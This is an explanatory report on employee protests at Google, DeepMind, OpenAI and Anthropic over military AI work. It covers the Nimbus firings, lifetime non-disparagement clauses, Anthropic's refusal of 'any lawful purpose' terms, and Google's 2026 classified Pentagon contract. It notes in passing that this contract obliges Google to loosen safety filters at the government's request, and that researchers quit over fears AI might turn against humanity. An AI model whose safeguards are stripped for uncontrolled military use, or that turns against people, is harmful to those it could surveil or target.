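Google fired far more people in April 2024. Employees had been protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. On 16 April some of them held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week.

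One of the fired employees, an engineer, had been organising at Google on and off since the Maven campaign. In a farewell letter to colleagues, *GBye From Zora*, the engineer describes joining the Kurian sit-in expecting to be fired, starting to think it would not happen, and being fired the next day. Zora says Google fired 50 people in total, many of whom had not taken part in the sit-in. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it fired was personally involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings. Both statements could be true if Google counted people who had supported the protest without sitting in.

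The letter also gives an insider's view of the effects of the earlier firings. Before the sit-ins, Zora left flyers in office kitchens about a woman killed in Gaza, and was struck by how much more nerve-racking this small step felt than earlier organising. Zora blamed the 2019 firings and later mass layoffs. One person's account cannot show how common this fear was, but Zora had savings and had long been at odds with management, so people with more to lose were probably more cautious.

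Fired workers filed a complaint with the NLRB within weeks, arguing that Google had retaliated against protected activity. The complaint's current status is unclear. The workers face the same difficulty as the CBP protesters, because their main demand concerned a customer. The sit-in adds another difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that workers who seize their employer's property can lose the law's protection, although the NLRB has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages on the premises. Anyone Google fired who had not occupied an office would have a better case.

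Employees have had more success against rules that limit what they may discuss. The NLRB's *Google* (2024) docket lists a charge of "coercive rules" from August 2024 and a settlement in March 2025. The charge apparently concerned an instruction not to talk about the government's antitrust case against Google, rather than one about Nimbus.

### The lifetime ban on criticism

The most recent dispute is about what people may say after they leave. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work and criticised it publicly. Her contract contained a non-disparagement clause, which indefinitely barred her from criticising the company. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google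 is different".

Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the restriction to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report of 3 November. Staff feared that the clause would stop researchers from warning the public about risks in the technology they build. They asked Google to remove it from contracts they had already signed.

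An executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who had left. This gives former employees some reassurance, but the clause is still in their contracts, and future managers might take a different view. A spokesperson also said that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond the end of employment. That change does not help people with older contracts, and it appears to leave current employees bound for as long as they stay. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

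British law already limits such a clause. A contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which broadly means reporting a crime, a danger to health and safety or certain other kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest. That could cover a researcher who reveals a dangerous fault in a model, but it is much less likely to cover one who only objects to Google selling lawful services to an army. People with ethical objections therefore have the most to gain from getting the clause removed.

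Google may yet remove it. Steinhorn (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that the company was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively. No one else has reported this, and her publisher, the Worker Agency, campaigns for labour causes.

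## Has the 2018 model worked for employees of AI companies since?

Organisers and scholars still cite the Maven campaign as proof that staff can influence what an AI company sells. The closest test came on 27 April 2026, when more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a contract for such work the same day. Other protests that year had smaller, less certain effects than the Maven campaign.

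### Who cites 2018, and for what

The organisers of the April letter took direct inspiration from Maven, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Tech workers interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) also named Maven among the campaigns that inspired them, though they knew organising could bring retaliation. Andrias (2026), a labour law professor at Columbia, goes further in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*. She wrote of the Maven campaign, "It worked," and said that employees across the industry learned they could exercise real power by acting together.

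Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued more carefully that AI researchers had a lot of leverage because companies could not easily replace them. Google was also more exposed than a firm like Palantir because it depends on the public using its services. Belfield quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who in 2019 advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

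Brookings has made the same case about frontier AI companies, citing a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated by threatening to leave together. The threat was unusually safe because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

Belfield also described how this power could fade. Universities might train more researchers, or companies might turn to work that needed less skill. Newcomers might not share the values of a community whose members had all attended the same small conferences.

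A shortage of AI researchers only helps a protest if those researchers object to the work, and surveys suggest that this depends on how the work will be used. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In it, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed other researchers working on military logistics. Most (59%) supported Google's exit from Maven, and 9% opposed it.

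Researchers in industry may be less opposed than this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies and found that 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects and nearly 40% felt neutral. CSET later noted that only about 1.4% of the people approached had responded, so the percentages are rough. People are also more likely to say they would resign than to actually resign.

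These differences matter when a contract covers general-purpose AI. The same model can plan supply routes and help choose targets, so someone who would resign over an autonomous weapon may stay if the contract merely doesn't rule one out.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By early 2026 it wanted their models on classified networks, which the military uses for sensitive work such as mission planning and targeting. It asked for "any lawful purpose" terms, which would let it use the models for anything legal, with no further binding limits from the companies.

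Anthropic insisted on two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous weapons. The first mattered because, according to legal experts who spoke to Nolan, US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept the company's terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

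The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The government argued that a start-up had no right to dictate national policy. It designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label previously reserved for companies tied to adversary governments, and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

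Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### The Google petitions and the contract

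Google researchers began organising in February, while Anthropic was still negotiating. They petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that allowed surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human oversight. The petition had more than 100 signatures when the news broke, according to The Decoder, and later reached about 250. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse these uses, according to Fortune (2026).

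The April letter to Pichai went further and asked Google to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that the signers warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. The organisers said Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they thought it was unenforceable. Pentagon policy barred outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that Google also could not monitor use on networks cut off from its own.

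Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter had been public for only a few hours, so it could hardly have influenced the negotiations. But the February petition had given executives two months' notice of the objections.

Google has not published the contract, but Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the main terms second-hand. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract lists two purposes for which the Pentagon "should not" use the system: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. But Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters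 at the government's request.

Legal experts told The Decoder that the safeguards therefore carry no legal weight. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that if a filter stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

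Kent Walker, who had also announced the arrangements for winding down Maven in 2019, defended the deal in a memo to staff the next day. His main points, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, were that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days, that other major AI companies took the same approach, and that governments could already use open-source AI for national security. The last point is weak, because the Pentagon would not have needed Gemini if open-source models were enough. Walker agreed that AI was "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but the contract gave Google no power to prevent either.

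### Why 2026 went differently

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 5,000 in the end | Over 600 on the day, about 1,000 a week later |
| Share of workforce | About 5% when 4,000 had signed | About 0.5%, if Alphabet employs roughly 190,000 |
| Demand | Cancel Maven and never build "warfare technology" | Refuse all classified work |
| Rival suppliers | Amazon and Microsoft did similar work, and defence firms offered to take over | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
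| Government pressure | Public criticism | The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk |
| Result | Google let the contract expire | Google signed the same day |

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. This could explain why a much smaller share of the workforce signed, but it is a less convincing explanation for the leading AI researchers. Lovely argued in May that their power was near its peak, since companies still paid some of them enormous sums and would until AI could do AI research by itself. If so, Google ignored its researchers when they were about as hard to replace as they would ever be. But few of them quit. About a dozen people resigned over Maven, while Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who left over the 2026 contract,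 knew of only one other person who had done so as of early summer.

Laura Nolan also blamed weaker internal channels. She said Google closed many mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had not heard of the letter, because Google never clearly announced the negotiations or the deal. This probably reduced the number of signatures too. Weaker channels do not explain why executives were unmoved by 20 directors and vice presidents, who could reach them without a mailing list.

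In 2026 Google could defend its deal by pointing to competitors that had also agreed, a defence it lacked in 2018, though it could point to other suppliers then too. The bigger change was that refusing had become riskier. Google would have been the second large AI company to refuse, just after the government had punished the first. In 2018 it gave up at most $15 million in current business, and generals criticised it, but it faced no known penalty. The 2026 deal extended an agreement worth up to $200 million. Executives could also see what they had given up in 2018, since Maven has grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

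The threat of punishment is probably the best single explanation for why Google accepted such weak terms. But Google was already rebuilding its military business and had dropped its pledge against AI weapons a year before the Anthropic dispute, so it may well have wanted a contract even without the threat.

Secrecy matters more for future protests. Maven began in secret too, but once it leaked, staff could argue about a particular tool and how analysts used it. On a classified network, neither Google nor its employees will normally learn what the Pentagon asks Gemini to do. Employees knew enough in April to object to the terms, but they may never learn of a use that would turn more of their colleagues against the contract.

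### Turner's attempt

Turner expected another mass petition to fail. He reasoned that Google could manage without 100 ordinary researchers but not without a few of its stars, and that one star might be enough. He had in mind Dean, who co-led the Gemini project and had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, and helped organise the February petition partly to show Dean that colleagues would back him.

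Turner also wanted executives to have a specific alternative. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes drafting 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms. Under his proposal, a review body would advise on contracts, and executives could overrule it only if they later told AI staff. This would have given objectors a recognised role in Google's procedures, as the privacy team had during Dragonfly.

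Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, breaking with Google's public silence, and met Turner for lunch. Turner also sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior employees reviewed it, but Turner says the senior staff never got back to him. Turner learned of the contract from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and left Google on 9 June.

Turner thinks the plan failed because people with power would not risk using it. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, since otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. That inference is weak because Dean could have made the threat and still failed to get them, especially if executives feared the government more than his departure. Turner's account is also one-sided. Hassabis had publicly defended the 2025 change to Google's AI principles, saying that the company needed to work with governments,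 so he may have disagreed with Turner on the merits. Dean left Google in August 2026, but neither he nor Google has publicly linked his departure to the contract.

Turner concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws, because it cannot rely on individuals to stand firm. DeepMind's history shows that contracts can fail too. Hassabis has said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement barred military and intelligence uses of its technology. Such a term has little effect if the people entitled to enforce it change their minds, or if nobody outside the company can enforce it.

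### Where dissent had some effect

The New York Times reported in *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor* (2026) that some Pentagon officials feared Google might back out again, as it had in 2018, and that its employees' support for Anthropic in court had added to their doubts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that Google's 2018 withdrawal had also set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI. The officials' doubts may have slowed the 2026 deal, but they did not prevent it. They could even have made the Pentagon keener to deny Google a veto.

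In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web and Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that internal records showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Google apparently still had a process that could stop work on a particular weapon. No published evidence connects the decision to a staff campaign, and the review could not stop uses of Gemini that Google never hears about.

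Dissent had a clearer effect at OpenAI. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it signed its own classified deal soon after the government punished Anthropic. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, left. Altman apologised and said the company would renegotiate parts of the contract. Bullock later thought the published terms, unlike Google's, offered some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But OpenAI has released only part of the contract, and other clauses might weaken that guarantee.

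The employees had help from customers, which fits Belfield's point that companies serving the public are easier to pressure. Google signed two months later and faced much less scrutiny. The DeepMind researcher suspected the company hoped people had moved on.

### Resignations and unions

Sofia Liguori, whose contract later set off the dispute over criticism of Google, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

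Other DeepMind employees in Britain have tried to build more lasting pressure by voting in May to unionise, a first at a frontier AI company. One told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to restore the leverage staff had lost. According to a Guardian report quoted by Lovely, they wanted a commitment against technology whose primary purpose is to cause harm, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

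If Google refused, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would make minor updates but avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly. This could harm Google considerably without anyone resigning. But they planned to avoid detection, and managers have no reason to negotiate over a slowdown they do not notice.

In November 2026 the British trade union Prospect reached an access agreement with Google. Such agreements let union officials meet and recruit employees, but do not oblige the employer to bargain. Even if a British union wins legal recognition, the employer normally has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so negotiating over the ethical demands would need Google's consent. American employees face a harder task because US employers can delay recognising a union for months or years, as Andrias notes in the version of her essay republished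 by IPS Journal.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used letters and resignations. More than 100 OpenAI staff signed the joint letter with Google employees, and in the autumn a wave of researchers left AI companies over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.
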